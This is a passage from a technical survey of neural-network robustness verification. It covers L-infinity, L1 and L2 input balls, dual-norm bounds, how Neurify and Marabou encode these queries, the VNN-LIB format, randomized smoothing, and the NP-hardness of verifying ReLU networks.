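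L-infinity suits errors that affect every input a little, such as sensor noise with a hard limit or the rounding of pixel values to whole numbers. It doesn't cover large changes to a few inputs. For example, a proof at ε = 1 doesn't apply to an image in which one dead pixel has dropped from 200 to 0.

An L1 bound limits the total change across all inputs, whether it falls on one input or is spread over many. This suits cases such as a few faulty sensors or an attacker who can alter a small part of an image. For yes-or-no features, such as the permissions of an Android app, the L1 distance between two real apps is the number of features that differ.

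A box can also describe a large change to one pixel, but only if the user specifies which pixel. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark picks the pixels at random. A proof for one pixel does not cover the same change to other pixels, whereas the L1 ball includes that change at any position.

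L2 lies in between, allowing a fairly large change to one input or small changes to many. It is a natural measure for random noise because independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d inputs nearly always has an L2 norm close to σ√d when d is large.

Modest L1 and L2 balls exclude some changes that people barely notice. Raising all 30,000 input values of DAVE, the self-driving network, by 1 is a change of 1 in L-infinity, about 173 in L2 and 30,000 in L1. None of the three norms matches human perception well. Moving an image sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but greatly changes the values along sharp edges, so the moved image is far from the original in all three norms.

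A conference reviewer of the Neurify paper by Wang and colleagues was partly unconvinced that this kind of verification matters, because it gives certainty about only "a tiny sliver of the possible attack space". The objection also applies to L1 and L2 proofs. Supporting more norms covers slightly more of that space, which is useful when one of the added norms matches a known source of error.

Inputs with different units are also a problem for L1 and L2. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take some inputs in feet and others in radians, and a sum of the two has no physical meaning. Rescaling the inputs makes the sum possible, but the result then depends on the scales chosen. A box avoids this because each input can have its own range in its own units.

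### The range of a linear function over each ball

Both tools bound a network's outputs with linear functions, so they need to know how large a linear function can get within the input set. There is an exact formula for each norm. Over the ball of radius ε around x0, the function w·x + c has

largest value w·x0 + c + ε‖w‖\* and smallest value w·x0 + c − ε‖w‖\*.

Here w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, which depends on the shape of the ball:

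| Input ball | Dual norm ‖w‖\* | How the inputs change at the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | sum of all \|w_i\| | each by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the w_i² | in proportion to their weights |
| L1 | largest \|w_i\| | only the input with the largest weight changes, by the full ε |

The L1 and L-infinity norms are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. If a linear function has 784 weights, all of size w, then changing the input by up to ε can raise its output by at most 784wε when the change is measured in L-infinity, 28wε in L2 and wε in L1.

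The formula comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds a weighted sum of changes by the norm of the changes times the dual norm of the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method that lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute robustness bounds together without showing each other their data. The method traces linear bounds back to the inputs, then applies the formula once for each unit. The protocol checks only L-infinity robustness, but the paper states the formula for every norm in this family.

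Their relaxation of an unstable ReLU uses the same two parallel lines as Neurify's. Neurify also expresses each unit's bounds as equations in the network's inputs, so its bounding step could in principle handle L1 and L2 with hardly any extra computation, by using a different dual norm wherever it computes numerical bounds from an equation.

The formula is exact for a whole ball, but real inputs often have limits. If a pixel can't exceed 255, a value of 100 can rise by only 155, even when the L1 radius is 200. Applying such limits to an L-infinity box leaves a smaller box, so the calculation stays exact. Applying them to an L1 diamond or a round L2 ball leaves a shape that is no longer a ball, so the formula's bound is still valid but may be looser than necessary.

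### The two-input network in three norms

In the worked example, x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. This input square is the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The L2 ball of the same radius and center is a disc inside the square, and the L1 ball is a diamond inside the square.

Both hidden sums, a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2, have weights of size 1. The dual norm is therefore 2 on the box, √2 on the disc and 1 on the diamond, and both sums range from −r to r, where r is that number. Neurify's upper line for a ReLU with this range is a/2 + r/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

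y ≤ x1 + r.

On all three balls x1 can be as large as 1, so the bound on y is 1 + r.

| | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a1 and of a2 | −2 to 2 | −1.41 to 1.41 | −1 to 1 |
| Relaxed upper bound on y | 3 | 2.41 | 2 |
| True maximum of y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum of ReLU(a1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The bound is tight enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 on the disc and the diamond, but the box needs case splits. The true maximum of y is 2 on all three balls, reached at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the requirement holds on each of them and the norm affects only how hard this is to prove.

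For other properties, the norm changes the answer. Suppose ReLU(a1) must never exceed 1.5. On the box, this fails at x1 = x2 = 1, where the ReLU outputs 2. That corner lies outside the disc and the diamond. The largest output is √2 on the disc, at x1 = x2 ≈ 0.71, and 1 on the diamond, so the property holds on both.

The L2 proof also gives an L-infinity guarantee on a smaller box, of radius 1/√2 (about 0.71), as in the table of radii above. On that box a1 can reach 1.41, which is still within the limit.

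### Neurify's evidence for each norm

Wang and colleagues list all three norms among the input constraints that Neurify supports, but their evidence for the three is very uneven.

L-infinity is the main norm. It fits Neurify's bounding step without changes because it already gives each input a range. The Neurify paper uses it for all four digit networks and for DAVE.

The L1 results come from DAVE alone. The test used ten images, a one-hour time limit per query and the same 30-degree steering limit as the other tests on this network.

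| L1 radius ε | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 700 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

These L1 radii are larger numbers than the L-infinity ones, but they allow much less total change. Neurify proved five of the ten images safe at an L-infinity radius of ε = 1 and only one at ε = 2. On this network, an L-infinity change of 1 can add up to 30,000, while an L1 change of 200 spread evenly is less than 0.007 per input value. If colour values run from 0 to 255, even the largest L1 radius in the test is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white, which requires a change of 765 because each pixel has three values. Neither set of proofs implies the other, since the L1 proofs cover a change of 200 to any one value and the L-infinity proofs cover small changes to all the values at once.

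Wang and colleagues say that Neurify uses the Gurobi optimiser for L2 properties, but they report no L2 results. They list four types of property that Neurify proved on DAVE, which are L-infinity, L1, brightness and contrast.

Their description also contains some slips that matter to anyone who wants to reproduce it. They write the extra constraints as

Σ|x_i| ≤ ε for L1 and Σx_i² ≤ ε for L2.

In both formulas, x_i has to mean the change in an input, because otherwise the ball would be centred on an all-zero image. The L2 formula should also have ε² instead of ε on the right-hand side. As printed, it describes a ball of radius √ε, which is too small when ε is above 1 and too large when ε is below 1. For example, ε = 100 gives a radius of 10, and ε = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.5.

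Wang and colleagues also say that neither constraint is linear and that they use solvers that support quadratic constraints. The L1 constraint isn't linear as written, but a few extra variables turn it into a set of linear constraints that an ordinary linear solver can handle, as the next part shows for Marabou. Wang and colleagues may have done this for their L1 tests, since Neurify includes a linear solver, lp_solve, and they mention Gurobi only for L2, but they don't give the encoding.

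For L2, the main text refers to quadratic constraints, while the appendix has linear constraints and a quadratic objective. These are two different ways to set up the problem, and both are valid:

- With a quadratic constraint, the solver looks for an input inside the ball that violates the property according to the relaxed equations.
- With a quadratic objective, the solver finds the input closest to x0 that violates the property according to the relaxed equations. Neurify would then compare its squared distance with ε².

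In the worked example, Neurify's relaxed bound for the square is y ≤ x1 + 2. The closest input at which this bound reaches 2.5 is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0. Its squared distance is 0.25, which is less than 1, so the point is in the disc and becomes a candidate counterexample. The real network gives y = 1 there, so the candidate is spurious.

The bounds in the table for the three norms would have ruled out this candidate, since y can't exceed 2.41 on the disc. The difference is where the ball enters the calculation. Wang and colleagues describe the L1 and L2 limits as additional constraints, which suggests that Neurify still computes the bounds on the hidden units from a range for each input, and so from the box around the ball. In that case Neurify would have to split. After it splits on a1, the bound for the active side is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This is at most 2.5 on the diamond, which is just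 low enough, but it reaches 2.58 on the disc, so Neurify would need a second split there. The dual-norm formula requires no splits for either ball.

Either way the results are sound, because the box contains the whole ball. Splitting on every unstable ReLU would still settle the query eventually. Once all phases are fixed, the remaining problem for L2 is to minimize or maximize a linear function over a ball cut by flat boundaries. That problem is convex, so a solver like Gurobi can solve it to within its numerical tolerance.

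### Exact L1 queries in Marabou

Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints through its Python interface, so a user can write an L1 ball exactly. The absolute values are the only obstacle. One way round them is to add a variable t_i for each input and require

x_i − x0_i ≤ t_i, x0_i − x_i ≤ t_i and t_1 + t_2 + … + t_d ≤ ε.

The first two constraints make t_i at least as large as the change in input i, in either direction. The third keeps the total change to at most ε. Together they allow every input in the ball, because setting each t_i to |x_i − x0_i| satisfies all three.

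This takes d new variables and 2d + 1 inequalities. A 784-pixel image needs 784 variables and 1,569 inequalities, and DAVE would need 30,000 and 60,001. The simplex method also adds a variable for each inequality to turn it into an equation, so the 784-pixel image needs 2,353 extra variables in total.

A second, smaller encoding represents each input as x_i = x0_i + p_i − m_i, where p_i is an increase and m_i is a decrease, both non-negative, and limits the sum of all the p_i and m_i to ε. For 784 pixels, this takes 784 equations, one inequality and 1,569 extra variables, including those that simplex adds.

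Marabou's complete search also supports a built-in absolute value constraint, which would let the user write t_i = |x_i − x0_i| directly, but the inequalities are a better choice here. Absolute value has two linear pieces, as a ReLU does, so each pixel that can increase or decrease would add another constraint for Marabou to split on. The inequalities avoid this because the query only requires the total change to be small. A query that requires a minimum change would need absolute values, because the allowed inputs surround a hole and linear constraints can't describe them without splitting into cases.

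With only two inputs, the extra variables are unnecessary. The diamond in the worked example is the set of points that satisfy

−1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1.

These happen to be limits on the two hidden sums, so in Marabou the user can set the bounds of a1 and a2 to −1 and 1. Marabou then gets the relaxed bound y ≤ 2 from the previous table and can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting. In general, describing the diamond without extra variables takes one inequality for each combination of plus and minus signs, or 2^d inequalities for d inputs, so images require the extra variables.

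An L1 query in this form contains only linear constraints and ReLUs, so Marabou's search is still complete, but its bounds may be looser than necessary. Wu and colleagues describe how the part of Marabou that analyses whole layers works from the current range of each variable. It therefore starts from the box around the diamond, a weakness Neurify seems to share. The linear solver uses the sum constraint to rule out many combinations that the box would allow, but its triangles are still based on the looser ranges, and more ReLUs may count as unstable.

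### Why L2 is harder for Marabou

An L2 ball has a curved surface, so a finite number of linear constraints can't describe it exactly. To describe it in Marabou, the user would have to encode the square of the change to each input. Marabou 2.0 supports a "bi-linear" constraint, which sets one variable equal to the product of two others. If it accepts the same variable for both factors, the user could define s_i as the square of the change to input i and require the sum of the s_i to be at most ε².

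Wu and colleagues list the preprocessor, the layer-by-layer analysis and the interface to Gurobi as the parts of Marabou that support bi-linear constraints. The complete search and the refinement mode for sigmoid and tanh don't support them, and Marabou can't produce proof certificates for them. Gurobi can handle quadratic constraints, but Marabou sends it only a linear relaxation of any function that isn't piecewise linear.

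The relaxation makes Marabou incomplete, because a solution of the relaxed problem may be an input outside the ball, and Marabou cannot refine the products to exclude it. An UNSAT answer is still sound, because the relaxation contains every solution of the original problem.

The relaxation is also very loose when there are many inputs. For a change δ between −ε and ε, the usual linear relaxation of s = δ² consists of s ≥ 0, s ≥ 2εδ − ε², s ≥ −2εδ − ε² and s ≤ ε². If δ is ε/2, these constraints allow s = 0, so every pixel can change by ε/2 without counting toward the L2 limit. For 784 pixels, such a change has an L2 size of 14ε. The relaxed constraint therefore does little more than restrict the changes to half the box.

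A better way to get a sound L2 guarantee from Marabou uses only linear constraints. An L2 ball of radius ε lies inside both the box of radius ε and the L1 ball of radius ε√d, so the user can ask Marabou to check the intersection of the two. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the property holds on the L2 ball too.

In the two-input example, the overlap of the square and the diamond of radius √2 is a regular octagon that fits tightly around the disc. The maximum of a1 is √2 on both the octagon and the disc. Marabou can therefore prove that ReLU(a1) never exceeds 1.5 on the disc, even though it does on the square.

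The fit is worse for images, but much better than with products. For 784 pixels, the point of the overlap furthest from the centre changes 28 pixels by ε each, so its L2 norm is about 5.3ε.

If Marabou returns SAT, the user has to measure how far the counterexample is from x0. If the distance is at most ε, the counterexample is real. If it is more, the answer settles nothing about the ball, but the user can add a linear constraint that cuts off this point and run the query again. Writing v for the list of changes at the point, the constraint is

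v·(x − x0) ≤ ε‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the L2 size of v.

This cut excludes the unwanted point but keeps every input in the ball. Each cut brings the surrounding shape a little closer to the ball. In high dimensions the number of cuts could become enormous, so this procedure doesn't make Marabou a practical complete verifier for L2.

The simplest way to prove L2 robustness at radius ε is to prove L-infinity robustness at the same radius. This needs no extra constraints because the L-infinity box contains the L2 ball. It works only if the network is robust on the whole box, most of which lies outside the ball.

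### How the file format favoured boxes

L-infinity dominates published results partly because of the tools' algorithms and partly because of the benchmark format. Benchmarks come in VNN-LIB files, and the first version of that format suited boxes best. A typical file gives a lower and an upper limit for each input, followed by conditions on the outputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that competition queries can combine several such boxes with "or", and they list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. An L1 ball needs such constraints.

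Roy and colleagues give a slightly different account, writing that VNN-LIB 2.0 provides the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The two accounts probably differ because version 1.0 had no formal grammar. It used SMT solver notation, which makes sums and products easy to write, but each tool had its own parser and accepted its own variant. Benchmark designers who wanted every tool to read their files therefore had good reason to stick to ranges.

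Designers who needed more complex conditions often built them into the network. For example, one of the competition's benchmarks compares an aircraft taxiing controller with a simpler linear model, so its output condition also depends on the inputs. The benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, then a linear layer that computes the comparison.

The same method works for an L1 ball. Since |δ| = ReLU(δ) + ReLU(−δ), a few extra layers can compute the total change and return it as another output, which the file then limits to ε. But this adds two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for a small digit image. All of them are unstable if every pixel can go up or down, so the query becomes much harder than with Marabou's inequalities.

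VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar that includes addition, subtraction and multiplication. A file can therefore state an L2 ball directly. For the disc in the worked example, the assertion is

`(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))`

where X[0] and X[1] are the two inputs.

The L1 ball is harder to write than the L2 ball, even though it is easier to solve. The grammar has no absolute value, and it allows only the inputs, outputs and hidden values of a declared network as variables, so a user can't introduce the extra variables t_i directly. Version 2.0 does allow several networks in one query, so a user could declare a second, trivial network and use its inputs as the t_i.

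A tool can't necessarily solve a query just because the format can express it. In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 main-track benchmarks had both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0 versions, so none depended on the new features. Four extended-track benchmarks existed only in the 2.0 format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 versions when a file contained something they didn't recognize. Image benchmarks still tend to use L-infinity. For example, the vision transformer benchmark allows each value to change by up to 1/255, and the traffic sign benchmark uses radii from 1 to 15.

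Marabou 2.0 can read VNN-LIB files, but it came out two years before the new version of the format. Its Python interface is a more direct way to specify L1 queries.

### Other methods for L1 and L2

MIPVerify, a tool by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, much as Marabou does when it hands a whole query to Gurobi. It can search for the closest input that the network misclassifies, measuring distance in L-infinity, L1 or L2. The L-infinity and L1 objectives are linear once extra variables replace the absolute values, while the L2 objective is quadratic, as in the appendix to the Neurify paper. If the solver finishes, its answer is exact apart from numerical tolerances, so MIPVerify is the most direct choice for a complete L2 check of a small network. It also gives the distance to the nearest counterexample, whereas a query at a fixed ε only determines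 whether a counterexample exists within that distance.

For larger networks, bound propagation with dual norms is more practical. The CROWN family works this way, and the formula Song and colleagues state covers all three norms. Case splits on ReLUs, as in Neurify, can tighten the bounds. Cutting input ranges in half, as ReluVal does, works much better for a box than for a round ball, because each half is still a box. Half a round ball is no longer a ball, so the simple formula doesn't give an exact range for it.

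Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network without analysing the network's units. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so the proportion assigned to each class can't change much.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how far this argument reaches for Gaussian noise in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network picks the leading class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

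σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Other kinds of noise give guarantees in other norms. Laplace noise, for example, gives one for L1.

This method works for networks of any size and architecture because it only needs to run them. However, its guarantee is probabilistic. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the user estimates a lower limit from thousands of noisy samples, with a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the estimate is too high. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. It doesn't show that the original network, run once on the image without noise, is robust at any radius, which is what Marabou and Neurify check.

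## Why verification gets harder as networks grow

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases that Marabou and Neurify have to check. No known method avoids this growth on every network, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think none exists.

### The NP-completeness theorem

Katz and colleagues showed in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a query about a ReLU network is SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

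*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the original proof, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) extended the result.

One gap was that Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as evidence without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the phase of each ReLU instead. Once the phases are fixed, only a linear program remains, and any linear program that has a solution has one short enough to write down.

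The other gap was in the proof that the problem is hard, which translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. An example with four variables is

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

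A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation has to rule out values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues used a pair of ReLUs for this, but the pair excluded no values, an error they corrected in a longer version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange's fix uses ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which equals the distance from x to ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

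Each clause needs one more ReLU. For "p or q or r" it is ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 if at least one variable is 1 and 1 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 minus its value. The network's output y is the sum of the four distances minus the three clause terms:

| p, q, r, s | Sum of distances | Clause terms | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
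| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 2, and it equals 2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The query y ≥ 2 is therefore SAT exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

This network has a single hidden layer of 11 ReLUs (2n + m for n variables and m clauses), so the difficulty doesn't depend on many layers. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), or if each unit has at most two non-zero incoming weights.

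Proving that a query is UNSAT is just as hard, and no known form of proof is always short. A completed search tree is a proof, but it can have exponentially many leaves.

### What the theorem implies for trained networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can be fast on every network. But people don't train networks to encode logic puzzles, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Reluplex's results on ACAS Xu suggest that they sometimes are, since it needed far fewer splits than the theoretical maximum.

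Perhaps the hard networks depend on exactly tuned weights, and a little noise would make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method can take exponentially long on specially built problems but is fast on average once their numbers are slightly perturbed.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification remains hard when independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias. With a noise standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time on every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly.

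His proof also starts from 3-SAT. It builds a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true at once. The proof uses the known result that it is hard even to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so the query tests a threshold of 190. This margin and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but the noise stays smaller. With m clauses, the chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. If the two cases differed by only one clause, the margin would stay the same while the noise grew, and the argument would fail.

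Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the result only removes one possible reason to expect verification to be easier.

Verification is harder still when the weights are uncertain, for example because of memory faults, and the verifier has to consider every value they might take. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that each weighted sum then multiplies one unknown by another, so the constraints aren't linear even when every phase is fixed. The problem moves to a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger, even for networks without ReLUs. Marabou and Neurify rely on linear programming, so they can't simply treat the weights as extra inputs.

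### Cases that become polynomial

If a network has a fixed number of ReLUs, say ten, their phases can combine in at most 2^10 ways, and a verifier can solve a linear program for each combination. Sälzer and Lange note that verification then takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

Fixing the number of inputs also helps, because most combinations of phases then never occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes phase along a straight line in the input plane, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 50 ReLUs that is at most 1,276 regions, compared with about 10^15 combinations of phases. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes an algorithm that visits each region and solves a linear program there. Its running time is polynomial in the number of ReLUs but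 exponential in the number of inputs.

Ferlez and Shoukry also found a polynomial-time method for verifying deeper networks with a special structure, called two-level lattices, which compute minimums and maximums of linear functions. But they warn that rewriting an ordinary deep network in this form can make it exponentially larger.

Each additional hidden layer can divide every existing region again. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 ReLUs and five inputs, creates at most about 2.4 million regions. Over six such layers the limit is about 10^38, which is far below 2^300 but still too many to enumerate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general running time of enumerating regions as roughly n^(hd), for h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs and d inputs, which is polynomial if h and d are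 both fixed. The paper also shows that no method can do much better on all networks, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the depth is unlimited. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that this holds with only four ReLUs per layer. With one ReLU per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open.

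Such a narrow network can encode a 3-SAT formula because a single number can store many true-or-false choices. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The layers extract the digits one at a time and evaluate the clauses along the way. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between valid numbers, so a continuous function like a ReLU network can tell the digits apart.

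Depth also grows when a controller runs repeatedly, as in the search for loops in a robot's behaviour, because each step adds another copy of the network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks with four ReLUs per layer that feed their output back to their input. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden state.

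### What "size" means in practice

These theorems explain why no single number measures how hard a network is to verify. At least six quantities matter:

| Quantity | Effect on bounding | Effect on splitting |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | more arithmetic and larger linear programs | none directly |
| Unstable ReLUs | each adds relaxation error | each can double the number of cases |
| Depth | early errors grow in later layers | later ReLUs look unstable when they aren't |
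| Inputs | wider ranges at the same L-infinity ε | cutting one input range achieves less |
| ε | wider ranges and looser relaxations | more unstable ReLUs |
| Training | determines the weights, and so the ranges | determines which ReLUs are unstable |

The number of ReLUs, the figure people quote most often, mainly determines how much computation each step takes. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, and so quadruples the computation needed to pass bounds from one to the other. But a network with 10,000 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, may need fewer splits than a network with 300 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable.

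For the same network, a larger radius ε can make more ReLUs unstable. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.25, the two-input network has a1 = 0.25 and a2 = 0.75. An L-infinity change of ε can move each sum by up to 2ε. Up to ε = 0.125, both ReLUs are always active and the network is linear. Above that, the first ReLU is unstable, and above 0.375 both are.

Increasing ε makes verification harder only up to a point. In Neurify's refinement test, timeouts fell at the largest values of ε, where counterexamples were easier to find. The hardest queries tend to be those where the property barely holds or barely fails.

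### Five inputs and 784 inputs

More inputs make ReLUs unstable at smaller values of ε. Suppose a ReLU has d inputs of typical size 1 and weights of size w with random signs. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so its sum is typically about w√d from zero. An L-infinity change of ε can move all the terms in the same direction and shift the sum by wdε. The ReLU is therefore likely to become unstable when ε is around 1/√d, which is about 0.45 for five inputs and 0.036 for 784. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

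Extra inputs also explain why ReluVal's bisection works on ACAS Xu but not on images. If a sum has equal weights on all its inputs, halving one input's range narrows the sum's range by 10% when there are five inputs, but by only 0.06% when there are 784, as in an image. Ten levels of bisection produce 1,024 pieces. With five inputs, that is enough to cut each input's range into quarters, which makes the sum's range 75% narrower on every piece. With 784 inputs, ten levels make it only 0.6% narrower.

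Bisecting one pixel's range usually doesn't help much on an image, because many pixels each contribute a little to the result. It would help more if a few pixels dominated. Splitting on a ReLU avoids this problem because it removes all of that ReLU's relaxation error, however many inputs the ReLU has.

### How errors compound through layers

An error in an early layer's bounds affects every later layer. If the bounds on every unit in a layer are too loose by e, the bounds on a weighted sum in the next layer can be too loose by e times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Relaxing the ReLU applied to that sum may then add more error.

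Loose bounds can also make stable ReLUs look unstable. Suppose a second hidden layer follows the two-input network, and one of its units computes a3 = y − 2.5 before its ReLU. Since y never exceeds 2, this ReLU is always inactive and outputs 0. But the relaxed bound on y is 3, so the verifier calculates that a3 could reach 0.5 and treats the ReLU as unstable. If a later unit adds the outputs of ten such ReLUs, its computed upper bound is 5, although its true value is always 0.

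Case splits can tighten loose bounds. Once the verifier has split on both ReLUs in the first layer, the bound on y falls to 2. This is low enough to show that all ten later ReLUs are inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split on any of them.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reports tests that fit this pattern. Marabou, with DeepPoly bounds, settled 97 of 100 queries on a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers of 100 units, but only 33 of 100 on one with eight such layers. Both tests used the same images and ε. The deeper network also has more units and different weights, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

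### The limit on relaxing one ReLU at a time

Better relaxations can reduce these errors, but only up to a point. The triangle in Marabou's linear program is the tightest set of linear constraints on one ReLU's sum and output, given the range of the sum. Neurify and DeepPoly use looser versions of it, so for the same ranges, no choice of their lines can give a better bound than a linear program with all the triangles. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) call this limit the convex relaxation barrier and credit Salman and colleagues with identifying it.

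For the two-input network, the barrier is y ≤ 3 because the triangle relaxations allow both ReLUs to output 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where each actually outputs 1.

One way past the barrier still treats each ReLU separately but looks at its individual inputs instead of only their sum. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) can't exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. By the same reasoning, ReLU(x1 − x2) can't exceed 1 − x2. Adding these limits gives

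y ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is the true maximum, so the requirement y ≤ 2.5 needs no splits.

A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many limits of this kind. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the one that a given solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. They also showed that the advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In their tests, a fast bound propagation method based on these limits proved more images robust than a linear program that used the triangle for every ReLU.

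### Relaxing several ReLUs together

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link several ReLUs. In the example, the useful constraint is z1 + z2 ≤ 2, where z1 and z2 are the two outputs. Separate triangle relaxations can't express it, but a verifier can find it by checking all four combinations of ReLU phases and keeping the weakest limit on z1 + z2. The constraint then stays in the linear program and helps throughout the search.

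The amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the group. The method that Shmuel and Katz added to Marabou has to handle 4 combinations of signs for a pair of units, 20 for a group of three and 72 for a group of four. They therefore use groups of two or three and select only a few units, all from one layer. They choose units whose phases seem to influence the output most, much as a verifier chooses where to split. Marabou uses the new constraints only before the search starts and then returns to DeepPoly.

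Researchers compared this partial method with ordinary Marabou and with a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all units. The networks classify digits and have 280 to 800 hidden units. Many of these units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with 0. Each query could run for up to 235 minutes.

| Network | Queries | Marabou with DeepPoly | Partial method | Nearly all units |
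|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than ordinary Marabou, and 65 of the 99 extra queries were on the eight-layer network. Generating constraints for nearly all units usually took too long, although it did best on the network with products and softmax.

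The average time also fell, from 751 to 619 seconds, but each method's average covers only the queries it solved, so the two averages are for different sets of queries. The partial method was often slower on easy queries. It also runs extra linear programs to tighten the bounds before the search, and the test doesn't separate their contribution to the gain from that of the joint constraints. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with established multi-neuron methods such as PRIMA to future work.

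### Pruning and training for easier verification

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by pruning it. Pruning sets small weights to zero, which narrows the range of each sum. In the random-sign example above, removing 90% of the weights makes the L-infinity range about ten times narrower, while the sum's typical distance from zero shrinks only about threefold, so more ReLUs should be stable. Pruning can't guarantee an easy query, though, because verification remains NP-hard even when each unit has only two non-zero incoming weights.

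Training can also encourage stability directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

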